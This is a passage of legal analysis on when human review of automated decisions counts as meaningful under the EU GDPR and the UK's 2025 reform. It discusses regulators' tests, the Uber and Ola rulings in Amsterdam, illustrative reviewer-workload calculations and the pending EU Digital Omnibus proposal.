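| New York, section 402 | "Meaningful human review" | Public benefits and decisions that affect rights or safety | Review the system while it operates, though perhaps not each result | Courts, if someone challenges the agency | On a loose reading, results that nobody has examined |

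## What makes human involvement meaningful?

Article 22 could cover anywhere from 50 to 350 of the 1,000 dismissals, depending on how many managers had real influence. A decision falls outside the article if a person had real influence on it, so organisations have a strong reason to involve someone and some reason to spend as little on them as possible. Several regulators have published tests for whether human involvement is real, and courts in Amsterdam have had to decide this in a case against Uber.

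### The regulators' tests

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) are the common starting point in Europe. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), restates their test. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record in its data protection impact assessment how much people are involved and at what stage.

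The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, goes into more detail. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on a statute that now defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. It lists five criteria for the person involved:

- She reviews the decision at a point where her review can still affect it.
- She is able to influence the outcome.
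- She has the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- She has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- She takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The criteria for meaningful involvement apply every time a reviewer makes a decision about someone, and the list isn't exhaustive. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Entering the data doesn't count either. The ICO's consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, with final guidance to follow, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

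The Dutch authority published its own guidance in July 2025. The announcement, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes questions and examples under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The guidance pays more attention than the other tests to the reviewer's working conditions. An employee who is short of time or must use an unclear system may reach a different decision than she otherwise would.

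California's privacy regulations, which implement the state's consumer privacy act, cover tools that replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, as the CPPA, the state's privacy agency, explains in its replies to public comments. To "replace" means to make the decision without human involvement. According to the National Law Review, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

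An earlier CPPA draft would also have covered output that was a "key factor" in a person's decision, but the final text dropped this. The law firm Littler points out that an employer in California can therefore take a tool out of the regulations by giving a person a real part in the decision. Another firm, Lowenstein Sandler, says a similar test applies to a person who hears an appeal against an automated decision.

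### Six elements, and where the tests differ

The tests overlap enough to reduce to six elements. The Dutch guidance is missing from the table because it consists of questions, not criteria.

| Element | EU guidelines | UK draft | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | To change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | To make or change it |
| Competence | Enough to change the decision | Training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
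| Information beyond the output | All the relevant data | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | Any other information relevant to the decision |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not among the five criteria | Not mentioned |
| Timing | The impact assessment records the stage | Before the organisation applies the decision to the person | Implied, since the person must make or change the decision |
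| Records | In the impact assessment | Of how the person was involved in the decision | Not part of the definition |

Even where a test doesn't list time as an element, reviewers need enough of it to meet the other elements. A reviewer who has no time to open the file can't consider all the relevant data, however well trained she is.

Whether a review counts as meaningful can depend on how each law describes the information the reviewer must consider. Luis, the warehouse manager, checked the time-clock records behind Dana's score but not the personnel file that showed her approved leave. Under the UK wording, he could argue that he considered the data behind the decision. The ICO gives the example of an HR manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing clocking-in data, and treats that as meaningful involvement. The EU guidelines and the Californian definition seem to require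 more, because approved leave is relevant to a dismissal for absence. So Luis's check could satisfy SB 947 and still fail under California's privacy regulations. His employer would then have to meet the regulations' obligations for automated decisions, if it is large enough for them to apply.

The UK draft is the only one of these texts that expressly addresses whether spot checks are enough. Under the draft, they are insufficient because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. The EU guidelines leave the question open, but spot checks are probably insufficient under Article 22 too, because it protects each person separately.

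Simple rules are harder to classify. The UK draft describes a business that chooses which payment cards to accept. A person has made that decision, and the system that rejects a card only applies it. Uber could argue similarly that a manager decided to remove drivers below a certain average rating and the software only carried this out. The likely reply is that the draft reserves the word "decision" for outcomes that involve some evaluation of personal information, and an average of customers' ratings evaluates the driver, while a card's brand tells the shop nothing about the shopper. But two ideas in the draft are hard to reconcile. Someone who sets a rule may have made the decision, while someone who designs the system has had no part in it, and in a small company the same employee may do both. California's regulations are clearer. Littler warns that they may cover even a tool that screens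 out applicants without a certain certificate.

### The Uber and Ola cases in Amsterdam

Four drivers sued Uber after it permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that people had made these decisions. In its account to the court, quoted in *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG* (Zwenne, 2022), Uber said that software flagged possible fraud and a specialised risk team then investigated. Employees followed internal protocols with indicators of different kinds of fraud, and added facts they considered relevant from experience. Two employees had to agree to close an account, and if they disagreed, a third looked into it.

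The Amsterdam District Court accepted this on 11 March 2021. On the basis of Uber's explanation, it ruled that the closures followed "meaningful human intervention", as the law firm De Clercq reports. (Two weeks earlier the same court had declared Uber's closures solely automated and annulled them, but that was a default judgment, so Uber's description of its procedure played no part.)

The court also considered the period before the investigation, when the software responded to a fraud signal by blocking the driver's access to the app until he contacted Uber. The judges assumed that no person was involved in the block, but they still found no breach because it was temporary and had no lasting effect, so it didn't affect the driver significantly.

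On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal came to the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers. Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words that TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes. The court gave several reasons:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.
- It did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. The team worked in Krakow, far from the British and Portuguese drivers it judged.
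- Nothing showed that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.
- There were no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and only then decided whether to close his account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and nobody disputed this. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the judges found the interview made real human intervention plausible enough.

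The two courts considered the same procedure on paper but wanted different amounts of proof. The District Court asked whether the procedure, as Uber described it, gave people a real say. The Court of Appeal wanted evidence that it had worked that way in these cases. The strength of the unanimity rule as a safeguard also depends on how it works in practice. Two employees who investigate separately can catch each other's mistakes, but if both read the same protocol off the same screen, the second adds very little.

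The court gave the interview more weight than the regulators' tests would suggest, none of which requires a reviewer to speak to the person before deciding. It treated the conversation as evidence that somebody had considered the case. That is sensible but not conclusive, since a caller can read out the accusation, note the denial and close the account anyway.

Uber told journalists that the rulings concerned only a few UK drivers, whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances. The court did rule on the evidence in individual cases, and it did not hold that every closure by the risk team was automated. But Uber's evidence about the procedure as a whole lacked examples and figures.

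In two companion judgments on the same day, the court dealt with drivers' requests for information from Uber and its competitor Ola. The requests concerned software that sets fares, allocates rides or calculates "fraud probability scores", where a person could hardly review each result. Because a single ride matters little, the court looked at the combined effect of Uber's pricing and ride allocation decisions, which each have financial consequences and together determine what a driver earns. In 2021 the District Court had already ordered Ola to explain the logic behind one fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021).

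### What a driver loses when a person was involved

If a court finds that human involvement was meaningful, the person affected can lose the right to an explanation. The Court of Appeal read Article 15 narrowly, as giving that right only for solely automated decisions with significant effects. The three drivers whose reviewers were symbolic could therefore demand an explanation of how the software had assessed them, but the fourth, who did get a conversation, could not.

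Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, finds this reading understandable, because the provision is badly drafted, but not compelling. The provision gives a right to information about automated decision-making "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, which could also mean that the right extends further. The Austrian authority read it that way in 2020 and granted a request although the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. The objection is a good one, because a reviewer who is just careful enough to pass the test, but not to notice a mistake, leaves the driver worse off than having no reviewer. The driver can then neither rely on the ban nor find out what went wrong.

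Uber also argued that an explanation would expose its anti-fraud methods. The court said this couldn't justify refusing all information. Uber then failed to comply fully with the order for two drivers. In October 2023 the District Court held that it owed penalties of €4,000 a day, which had reached €584,000, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023).

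### Who has to prove it

Drivers who challenge a decision as fully automated rarely know what happened inside the company. In Dutch civil cases, whoever relies on a fact must normally prove it, but the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply. Zwenne (2023), in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie*, compares two Amsterdam rulings. In March 2023 the District Court held, in a case against Facebook, that the GDPR departs from the normal rule and that the controller must prove that its processing is lawful. Three weeks later the Court of Appeal took a middle course in the Uber case. The drivers had to assert, and if necessary prove, that the decisions were solely automated, but Uber had a heavier duty than usual to substantiate its denial because it held most of the information.

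The difference didn't matter for the three drivers because Uber substantiated so little. It would matter if a company produced credible but incomplete records, such as a log showing that an employee had each file open for several minutes but not what she considered. The company might still lose under the approach in the Facebook case, but under the Court of Appeal's approach the driver would have to prove that the employee had no real influence, which he can hardly do from outside the company.

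The court's reasons suggest that a company should be able to show who the reviewers were, how it trained them, what they looked at in this case, whether they heard the driver, and how often they have decided against the software. A database entry stating that an employee confirmed a closure at 10:42 doesn't show that the employee reviewed the case. The ICO draft requires a record of how the person was involved, which suggests that the reviewer should write a few words about the case itself. This also takes time, and a reviewer with hundreds of files will soon be pasting the same sentence into each.

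A draft impact assessment by the UK regulator, the ICO (2026), mentions evidence of inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement. The ICO also found that many employers who use automated tools in recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*.

### The Uber fine of 2026

In its 2023 judgment, the Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's permanent account closures for fraud was symbolic. The Dutch authority's €824,990,000 fine on Uber concerns different closures. According to CNIL, it covers only temporary closures for suspected fraud and closures for low ratings, where the authority found no human involvement.

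The regulator had no need to weigh a reviewer's authority, competence or time, since these matter only if a person was involved. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." The fine also covers a failure to inform drivers properly about automated decisions.

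Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, sets out Uber's objections. They need separate answers:

- Uber denies that it ever automated a permanent closure. This is a dispute about facts, and Uber's records should largely settle it.
- Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. That seems to be an argument about their effect, not about whether a person was involved. The District Court accepted something similar in 2021, but the authority takes the view that a driver who can't work loses income from the moment his account closes. Much may depend on how long the suspensions really lasted.
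- Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021 it closed 126 accounts in Europe because of low ratings.

The figure of 126 drivers covers only one year and one kind of closure, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million each, overstates the amount per driver. The case covers several years and includes suspensions for suspected fraud, which software triggered when, for example, it concluded that a driver had taken a detour to inflate the fare. The authority also calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, not per driver. It would be the second-largest GDPR fine so far.

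Uber has stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 there was no final judicial decision. Even if the courts uphold the full fine, they may say little about how much human involvement is enough. They could address that question if Uber produces evidence that employees looked at some of the low-rating cases.

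### Six hundred flags a day

Neither the regulators nor the Amsterdam courts have said how many minutes a case requires. Suppose a delivery platform's software flags 600 couriers' accounts a day for suspected fraud, and a reviewer checks each flag before the account closes. Two reviewers divide the cases between them and work seven hours each, which gives them 84 seconds per case. They see the reason for the flag and the trip data behind it, and click "close" or "keep". On a normal day they keep three of the 600 accounts open.

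Suppose also that 5% of the flags are wrong, so 30 honest couriers are on the list each day. The reviewers save at most three of them, and perhaps fewer, because an account they keep open may belong to someone who did commit fraud. At least 27 honest couriers therefore lose their accounts every day after a person has looked at their case.

The platform does well on some of the six elements. The reviewers have authority because they can keep any account open without asking anyone. The timing is right because they act before the account closes. Their competence is less certain. They know the list of fraud indicators, but suppose nobody has told them how often each one is wrong. The UK draft expects a reviewer to understand that sort of limitation. They have the flag and the trip data, but not the courier's explanation. The records consist of clicks and times.

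In those 84 seconds, a reviewer has to open the file, read it and decide. That is enough time to confirm that the data match the flag, but hardly enough to look for an innocent explanation. The platform would probably fail the EU guidelines' test on these facts, but a court would have to infer from the workload that the reviewers had no real influence, and they did keep three accounts open.

Giving each case 15 minutes instead of 84 seconds takes 9,000 minutes a day, so the platform needs 22 reviewers instead of two. This fixes the weakest element but may still not help the couriers much. For example, the software might flag a courier for a long detour he took because the police had closed a street. The trip data show only the detour, so a reviewer who studies them for longer will still close the account, and with more confidence.

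**Better information.** The platform could instead keep the review time at 84 seconds but have the app ask the courier for his side before a reviewer opens the file. If he writes that the street was closed, the reviewer can read that within her 84 seconds and either keep the account open or put the case aside to check the claim. This would cost far less than 20 extra staff and would probably save more couriers' accounts, though fraudsters will also send explanations, and checking takes time. It would also give the platform the kind of evidence that persuaded the Court of Appeal in the fourth driver's case.

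Making it slower to disagree with an automated decision can reduce a reviewer's authority. Suppose a reviewer can close an account with one click, but needs a supervisor's approval to keep it open, which takes ten minutes of her time. Each account she saves then takes as long as reviewing about seven other files. The rulebook still gives her the power to disagree, but she will learn not to use it, and a regulator who read only the rulebook would miss this.

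If accounts close as soon as the software flags them, and reviewers look at them that afternoon, all 600 closures take effect before a person has seen them. Under the UK draft, those closures have no meaningful human involvement, however careful the reviewers are. The platform could still argue that losing a few hours' work isn't a significant effect. That argument succeeded in 2021 but failed with the Dutch authority.

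**Spot checks.** Suppose the reviewers pick 60 flags at random and spend 14 minutes on each, while the other 540 accounts close automatically. If they are careful enough to spot every error, they will find about three wrong flags, 5% of 60. Three couriers are saved and 27 are not, so as a group they are no worse off than before. The legal position is quite different, because nobody has looked at the other 540 decisions. But the platform learns from the sample that about one flag in 20 is wrong, and perhaps which fraud indicator is responsible, which it could not learn from the hurried review of everyone. It could then correct the software. Spot checks are worth doing for that reason, but they can't replace a person's involvement in the other 540 decisions.

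The platform could also set the software to flag only the 60 most suspicious accounts, which would give two reviewers 14 minutes for each account. Some fraud would go unnoticed, and the platform would have to decide whether to accept that or pay for more reviewers.

The 84 seconds is an average, so the reviewers might spend 20 seconds on each of 540 clear cases, three hours in all, and 11 minutes on each of the 60 that look doubtful. That could be a sensible way to work. If an account was in use in London and Lisbon at the same moment, 20 seconds may be plenty. Whether the approach is sensible depends on who picks out the doubtful cases. If the software does, the 540 couriers are in the same situation as the insurance claims that Binns and Veale worried about, where an automated step decides who gets real attention. If the reviewers do, it depends on whether they could spot an innocent explanation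 in 20 seconds.

### Why a low overturn rate proves little

The platform's reviewers reversed the software's decisions in three cases, or 0.5% of the total. Whether such a low rate is a sign of rubber-stamping depends on how often the software is wrong.

| Share of flags that are wrong | Wrong flags per day | Most that three reversals can correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 3 | All of them |
| 5% | 30 | 10% |
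| 20% | 120 | 2.5% |

In the first row, excellent reviewers checking excellent software would overturn three flags a day, but careless reviewers might do the same by luck, so the overturn rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

A high overturn rate doesn't prove that human review is meaningful either. Reviewers who kept 60 randomly chosen accounts open each day would have an overturn rate of 10%. That is twenty times their colleagues' rate and would look impressive in a report to the regulator. But if 5% of the flags were wrong, these reviewers would save about three honest couriers a day, no more than before, and let 57 fraudsters carry on.

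To judge the reviewers, the platform needs to know how many errors they could have corrected. It can have experienced staff re-examine a random sample of cases without time pressure. It can also mix in old cases that it knows were decided wrongly, without consequences for the couriers concerned, and count how many the reviewers notice. If it adds 20 such cases over a week and they catch two, then three reversals a day seem to match the second row of the table rather than the first. The result is a rough guide, because 20 cases is a small sample and the reviewers may behave differently if they know about the test. Successful complaints are a poorer measure, because many people never complain.

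The overturn rate becomes useful when combined with other facts. Three reversals in 600 cases are much more suspicious if reviewers had 84 seconds per case and never heard from the couriers than if they spoke to every courier on the list. If a courier sues, the first set of facts gives judges good reason to doubt that a human influenced the decision. After the Amsterdam appeal ruling, a Dutch platform that wants to dispel that doubt will need to have measured its reviewers' work before the courier sued.

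## What changes when a ban becomes a permission with safeguards?

The delivery platform with 600 fraud flags a day pays two reviewers largely so that Article 22 won't apply to its account closures. It no longer needs them for that in the United Kingdom. Since 5 February 2026, an organisation there may generally let software alone close an account, refuse a loan or reject a job applicant, provided it informs the person and lets them challenge the decision. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made this change by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to the EU's Article 22, but the member states have resisted it.

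### The British definition

Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement." This puts into statute roughly what Bygrave proposed in 2000 and EU regulators adopted as guidance. The definition of a significant decision closely follows the EU's.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. For example, one loan officer might compare a payslip with a fixed income limit, while another receives a risk score computed from 200 variables. The second officer has less to add, so there is more reason to ask what she did. But heavy profiling alone doesn't make a decision solely automated. Beyond profiling, organisations have to rely on the regulator's five criteria, which are still in draft.

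The *SCHUFA* judgment doesn't bind British courts, because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left the EU's legal system, but they may take it into account. If a lender's staff sign off on whatever result the score produces, the lender's refusal is solely automated under Article 22A. It is unsettled in the UK whether the agency's calculation of the score is also a decision. The answer matters less there than in the EU, because even if it is, for most data the agency would have to give the borrower safeguards but would not need an exception to a ban.

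### What stays restricted

Article 22B keeps something close to the old ban for special categories of data, such as health data. Software alone may not make a significant decision based even partly on such data unless one of two conditions holds. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the data the decision is based on. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law, and the processing serves a substantial public interest.

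The word "entirely" makes the consent condition harder to meet. If Anna lets a British insurer use her medical records, and the insurer also buys her credit score without her consent, the condition is not met on a literal reading.

Article 22B also prohibits solely automated decisions where the organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests". The same Act created this legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people. An organisation using it doesn't have to weigh its interest against the person's. Presumably Parliament did not want to remove both that weighing and the human decision-maker.

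Most companies can avoid this restriction by relying on ordinary legitimate interests, though they still have to weigh their interests against those of the person affected. A British lender that uses no special categories of data therefore doesn't have to show that an automated decision was necessary for the contract, or get the customer's consent to it. EU regulators do not accept legitimate interests as a substitute for one of the three exceptions.

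### The four safeguards

Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant decision by software alone must have measures in place that:

- give the person information about such decisions taken about her;
- let her make representations about them;
- let her obtain human intervention;
- let her contest them.

The last three are the safeguards the EU requires for decisions based on a contract or consent. The British list applies to all significant, solely automated decisions, including those a law authorises, so no one has to look for the safeguards in a separate statute.

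Article 22C sets no deadline for human intervention and, unlike Austria's new law on administrative decisions, doesn't set the decision aside in the meantime. If software closes a British courier's account, he stays without work until somebody answers him. The article also doesn't expressly entitle him to reasons, although he can hardly contest the closure without knowing what caused it.

The Act also leaves unclear how thorough a human review must be. Article 22A treats a decision as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", but Article 22C requires only "human intervention". The Act's police provisions expressly require meaningful involvement when a person reconsiders a decision. A company could argue from this difference that a quick look is enough when a customer complains. The argument is weak, because an intervention that can't change anything would defeat the right to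 contest the decision, but Parliament could have ruled it out by adding "meaningful" to Article 22C.

The Dutch regulator objected that a person should have reviewed Uber's account closures first. British law no longer requires this for ordinary data, so an automated closure can be lawful from the moment it takes effect. Uber would still break the law if it failed to inform the driver or had nobody to hear the driver's complaint. Whatever data protection law permits, a British authority with discretion must still listen to anyone with something new to say, as the House of Lords required in *British Oxygen*. A British lender that offers loans to people in France must still comply with the EU's Article 22 for those customers.

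### A minister's power over the word "meaningful"

Article 22D allows the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, to specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The minister can also specify which kinds of decision do or do not have "similarly significant" effects, add to the safeguards, and specify what fails to satisfy them. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but can't amend them.

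The minister may add requirements to the safeguards but may not amend Article 22C. The power over definitions can either strengthen or weaken protection. A minister could declare that a reviewer with less than a minute per case is not meaningfully involved, which would help the couriers. A minister could also declare that approving a batch of closures after reading a summary counts as meaningful involvement. Those closures would then fall outside Article 22C, and the couriers would lose every safeguard even though the list itself had not changed. The closures would also fall outside Article 22B, so the restriction on health data would no longer apply.

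This power can help the law keep up with technology, and companies would welcome a definite answer on matters such as spot checks. But the definition decides whether people have any rights at all, so it should be as hard to amend as the rights themselves, and the Act makes it easier.

### Police forces and intelligence services

The Act's separate rules for the police cover only decisions with adverse effects. Software may use sensitive data to make these decisions only if the person has explicitly consented or a law requires or authorises the decision. Apart from that restriction, a police force must provide the same four safeguards as a company.

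Telling a suspect about an automated decision could ruin an investigation. Section 50C therefore lets a force withhold the safeguards where this is necessary for one of the listed reasons, such as avoiding prejudice to an investigation, protecting public security or protecting other people's rights. The force must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement. Unlike a company's customer, the suspect doesn't have to ask for this, but he can't give his side of the story because he doesn't know about the decision.

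The test for the intelligence services is much easier to pass. Under the amended section 96 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a decision counts as entirely automated only if nobody had "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision does not count if someone had that opportunity but did not use it.

Suppose software proposes 40 names each morning for a watch list, and anyone on the list is stopped and questioned at every border crossing. An officer can strike out names until noon, when the rest are added automatically. On Tuesday she is in meetings and never opens the proposed names, so Omar, who shares a name and birthday with a smuggler, is added to the watch list. The software used no sensitive data.

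| Who runs the list | Is the decision automated? | What follows for Omar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British intelligence service | No, because the officer had an opportunity to reject his name | The restriction on automated decisions doesn't apply |
| British police force | Yes, because nobody was meaningfully involved | Lawful, if he receives the safeguards or an officer properly reconsiders his case soon afterwards |
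| Police force in an EU member state | Yes, on the ordinary reading of "solely" | Unlawful unless a law authorises it and provides safeguards, including human intervention |

The answer for the intelligence service would be the same if the officer had opened the list and accepted all 40 names in ten seconds, because the test for the service depends on how the process is built, while the police test depends on what somebody did.

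The police provision already deals with secrecy by replacing the notice with a reconsideration that the suspect never hears about. An intelligence service could do the same, so its inability to invite targets to comment is a weak reason for the looser test. A better reason may be volume, if its systems sort far more people than its officers could examine, but wrong matches like Omar's also add up at that scale.

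### The code of practice and AI agents

The ICO is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, in addition to its draft guidance. Such a code carries more weight than guidance because courts must take its relevant provisions into account, though breaking it is not in itself unlawful. The code can't override the minister's regulations, so an organisation that designs its review process around the code may have to change that process later.

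AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, make the definition harder to apply. In a January 2026 report on these agents, the ICO said it expected them to increase automated decision-making, and that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they develop or deploy an agent.

Suppose a letting agency asks an AI agent to find a tenant for a flat. The agent writes to 80 applicants, checks their incomes, rejects 77 and presents three to an employee, who meets them and chooses one. She was meaningfully involved in the decisions about those three, but software alone rejected the other 77. Instructing the agent probably doesn't count as meaningful involvement in those rejections, just as designing a system doesn't under the ICO's draft guidance.

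If losing a flat is significant enough to trigger the safeguards, the agency must give the 77 people its AI agent rejected information and a way to reach a person. This duty is light compared with a ban, but the agency has to notice it. Nobody there set up a decision-making system. An employee typed a request, and the agent rejected people while carrying it out. To comply, the agency needs a log of whom the agent rejected and why.

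### The Commission's rewording of Article 22

The Commission's proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU digital laws, including the AI Act. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of cases in which such a decision is allowed, which are the three existing exceptions. It would also change the contract exception so that a solely automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

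The proposal allows automated decisions *only* in the listed cases, so decisions outside them would still be unlawful. Since *SCHUFA*, that is also the law under the present wording. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, therefore overstates the effect of the new wording when it objects that the article would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The change to "necessary" is more substantial. At present, a small bank with loan officers will struggle to show that it needed software to decide. Under the proposal, having loan officers would no longer count against it. In an interview for *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026), EDRi policy officer Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal warned that automation could become lawful simply because the business model depends on it.

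The contract must still require the decision, which limits the permission somewhat. A lender can't sensibly lend without deciding whether the applicant is likely to repay, so that decision qualifies, while a decision to sell her profile to an advertiser doesn't. This test works well for loans but badly for account closures, because any platform can argue that its contract with drivers requires it to decide who stays. The Platform Work Directive would address this for platform work by requiring a human decision whatever the GDPR permits, but most member states have yet to implement it.

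### Resistance in the Council and Parliament

The governments in the Council of the EU turned against the plan early. The Council's first draft, dated 20 February 2026, came from Cyprus, which then chaired its meetings. The German news site netzpolitik.org published the draft, and its report *Datenschutz-Reform* found that the draft deleted the Commission's change, so fully automated decisions would stay prohibited. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22.

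The Cypriot presidency explained its general reasoning in a note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). It argued that simplification should not lead to "substantive revisions of the core principles and concepts of the ...". It also pointed out that many governments had been troubled by the Commission's failure to carry out an impact assessment. The note lists 17 simplification measures in the compromise text, from longer deadlines for reporting data breaches to fewer cookie banners, and none of them concerns automated decisions.

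According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stopped the text at the end of June, and some of the governments involved wanted more deregulation. Caution was therefore only part of the reason for the delay.

The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, under the Irish presidency. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, describe its changes to the GDPR, including new rules on pseudonymised data, excessive requests and scientific research. Neither mentions a change to Article 22. The Council therefore appears to be entering the negotiations with the ban unchanged, though the mandate's wording is decisive.

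The European Parliament has no position yet. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the joint draft published by its civil liberties and industry committees on 25 June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera* reports that members then tabled 1,840 amendments and that the lead negotiators want a committee vote before February 2027. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the privacy organisation noyb sees most of the centre-right group leaning towards looser digital rules, the centre-left defending the status quo, and far-right groups increasingly opposed to the proposals.

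Negotiations between the institutions start only after Parliament has voted. Even if the rewording is dropped from this package, the question may return. Netzpolitik.org reports that the Commission has indicated a wider review of EU digital law could lead to a larger reform of the GDPR.

### Certainty and speed

Companies that want reform complain most about unclear rules. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, associations of technology companies blame overlapping and contradictory EU rules for unnecessary costs. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators' "maximalist readings" made reform necessary and that the Council's drafts give the same regulators even more power to interpret the law.

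The CJEU has confirmed regulators' reading of Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition. But the regulators' strict reading of "necessary" still rests on guidance, so an online lender can spend years not knowing whether its refusals are lawful.

The British approach reduces this risk, because a company that isn't sure whether its reviewers are meaningfully involved can comply anyway by giving everyone the safeguards, as long as it avoids special categories of data and the other restricted ground. A company in the EU can't do this, because offering human review doesn't make a decision lawful if no exception to the ban applies. But every change to the GDPR creates uncertainty for a while, and other laws build on its concepts. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) gives the example of platform workers, who rely on the GDPR for additional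 information and evidence when they use their rights under the Platform Work Directive.

The need for speed justifies skipping prior human review in some cases more than in others. A bank has to freeze an account within seconds if someone is emptying it, which is too fast for a human reviewer, but a loan refusal can usually wait a few hours. The law could exempt only urgent cases from prior review and require a person to look at each one promptly afterwards, whether or not the customer complains. Section 50C already imposes roughly that duty on the British police when they withhold the safeguards.

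### What review on request costs, and whom

Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants a year, and 500 of them should have had the loan. The lender can have people check every refusal before it is issued, quickly or carefully, or review only the cases of applicants who ask. Assume a careful review takes 15 minutes and catches four in five errors, while an 84-second check catches one in ten, as on the delivery platform. These invented figures illustrate what the choice depends on.

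| Procedure | Who asks | Hours of work a year | Wrong refusals corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick check of every refusal beforehand | Nobody needs to | 233 | 50 |
| Careful check of every refusal beforehand | Nobody needs to | 2,500 | 400 |
| Review on request, with a bare notice | 10% of those wrongly refused, 1% of the others | 36 | 40 |
| Review on request, with clear reasons | 50% of those wrongly refused, 5% of the others | 181 | 200 |

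Review on request with a bare notice corrects nearly as many mistakes as the quick check and costs the lender less than a sixth as much. This is the strongest argument for the British reform, because a ban that leads to hurried reviews wastes money. If the notice gives clear reasons and more people respond as a result, review on request corrects more mistakes than the quick check and still costs less. Only the careful check corrects more, and it costs almost 14 times as much.

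The third row of the table also shows the main objection. There, 460 people who should have had a loan don't get one, and 450 of them never complained. To complain, they had to read the notice, suspect a mistake, believe that complaining was worth the trouble, and find the time. People who are ill, read English badly or have been refused many times will do this less often, so the remaining mistakes will fall disproportionately on them. Even the 40 people whose complaints succeeded went without the money until somebody replied.

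Ponce Del Castillo argues that if a law no longer requires a company to document what it does, workers may find violations harder to prove, and courts may have to reconstruct facts that the company once had to record. The old British rule required the employer to show which exception covered an automated dismissal, while under the new one the employee has to make the first request.

As defenders of the reform can point out, this burden isn't new for many borrowers. An EU lender with a valid exception also refuses first and reviews on request, so for many loans the two systems differ less than the words "ban" and "permission" suggest. The burden is new for the driver or the job applicant whose case fits no exception, because in the EU the organisation must involve a person before the decision takes effect.

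### The incentive to pretend

Critics also expect permission to encourage token review. A lender that must provide human intervention has an incentive to keep it short, and Article 22C sets no minimum. For example, an employee might reject 60 complaints a day with the same paragraph, which would be intervention only in a minimal sense.

A ban probably gives organisations a stronger incentive to pretend that a person made the decision than a permission with safeguards does. In the EU, if no exception applies, the procedure is unlawful unless the employee's sign-off counts as meaningful. In the UK, an organisation gains much less by pretending, because if it admits that the decision was automated, it need only provide a notice and a complaints process. Under the old Article 22, an employer who admitted that its recruitment software decided alone was often admitting a breach. Now the employer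 can admit it and put the safeguards in place, and applicants learn that software rejected them.

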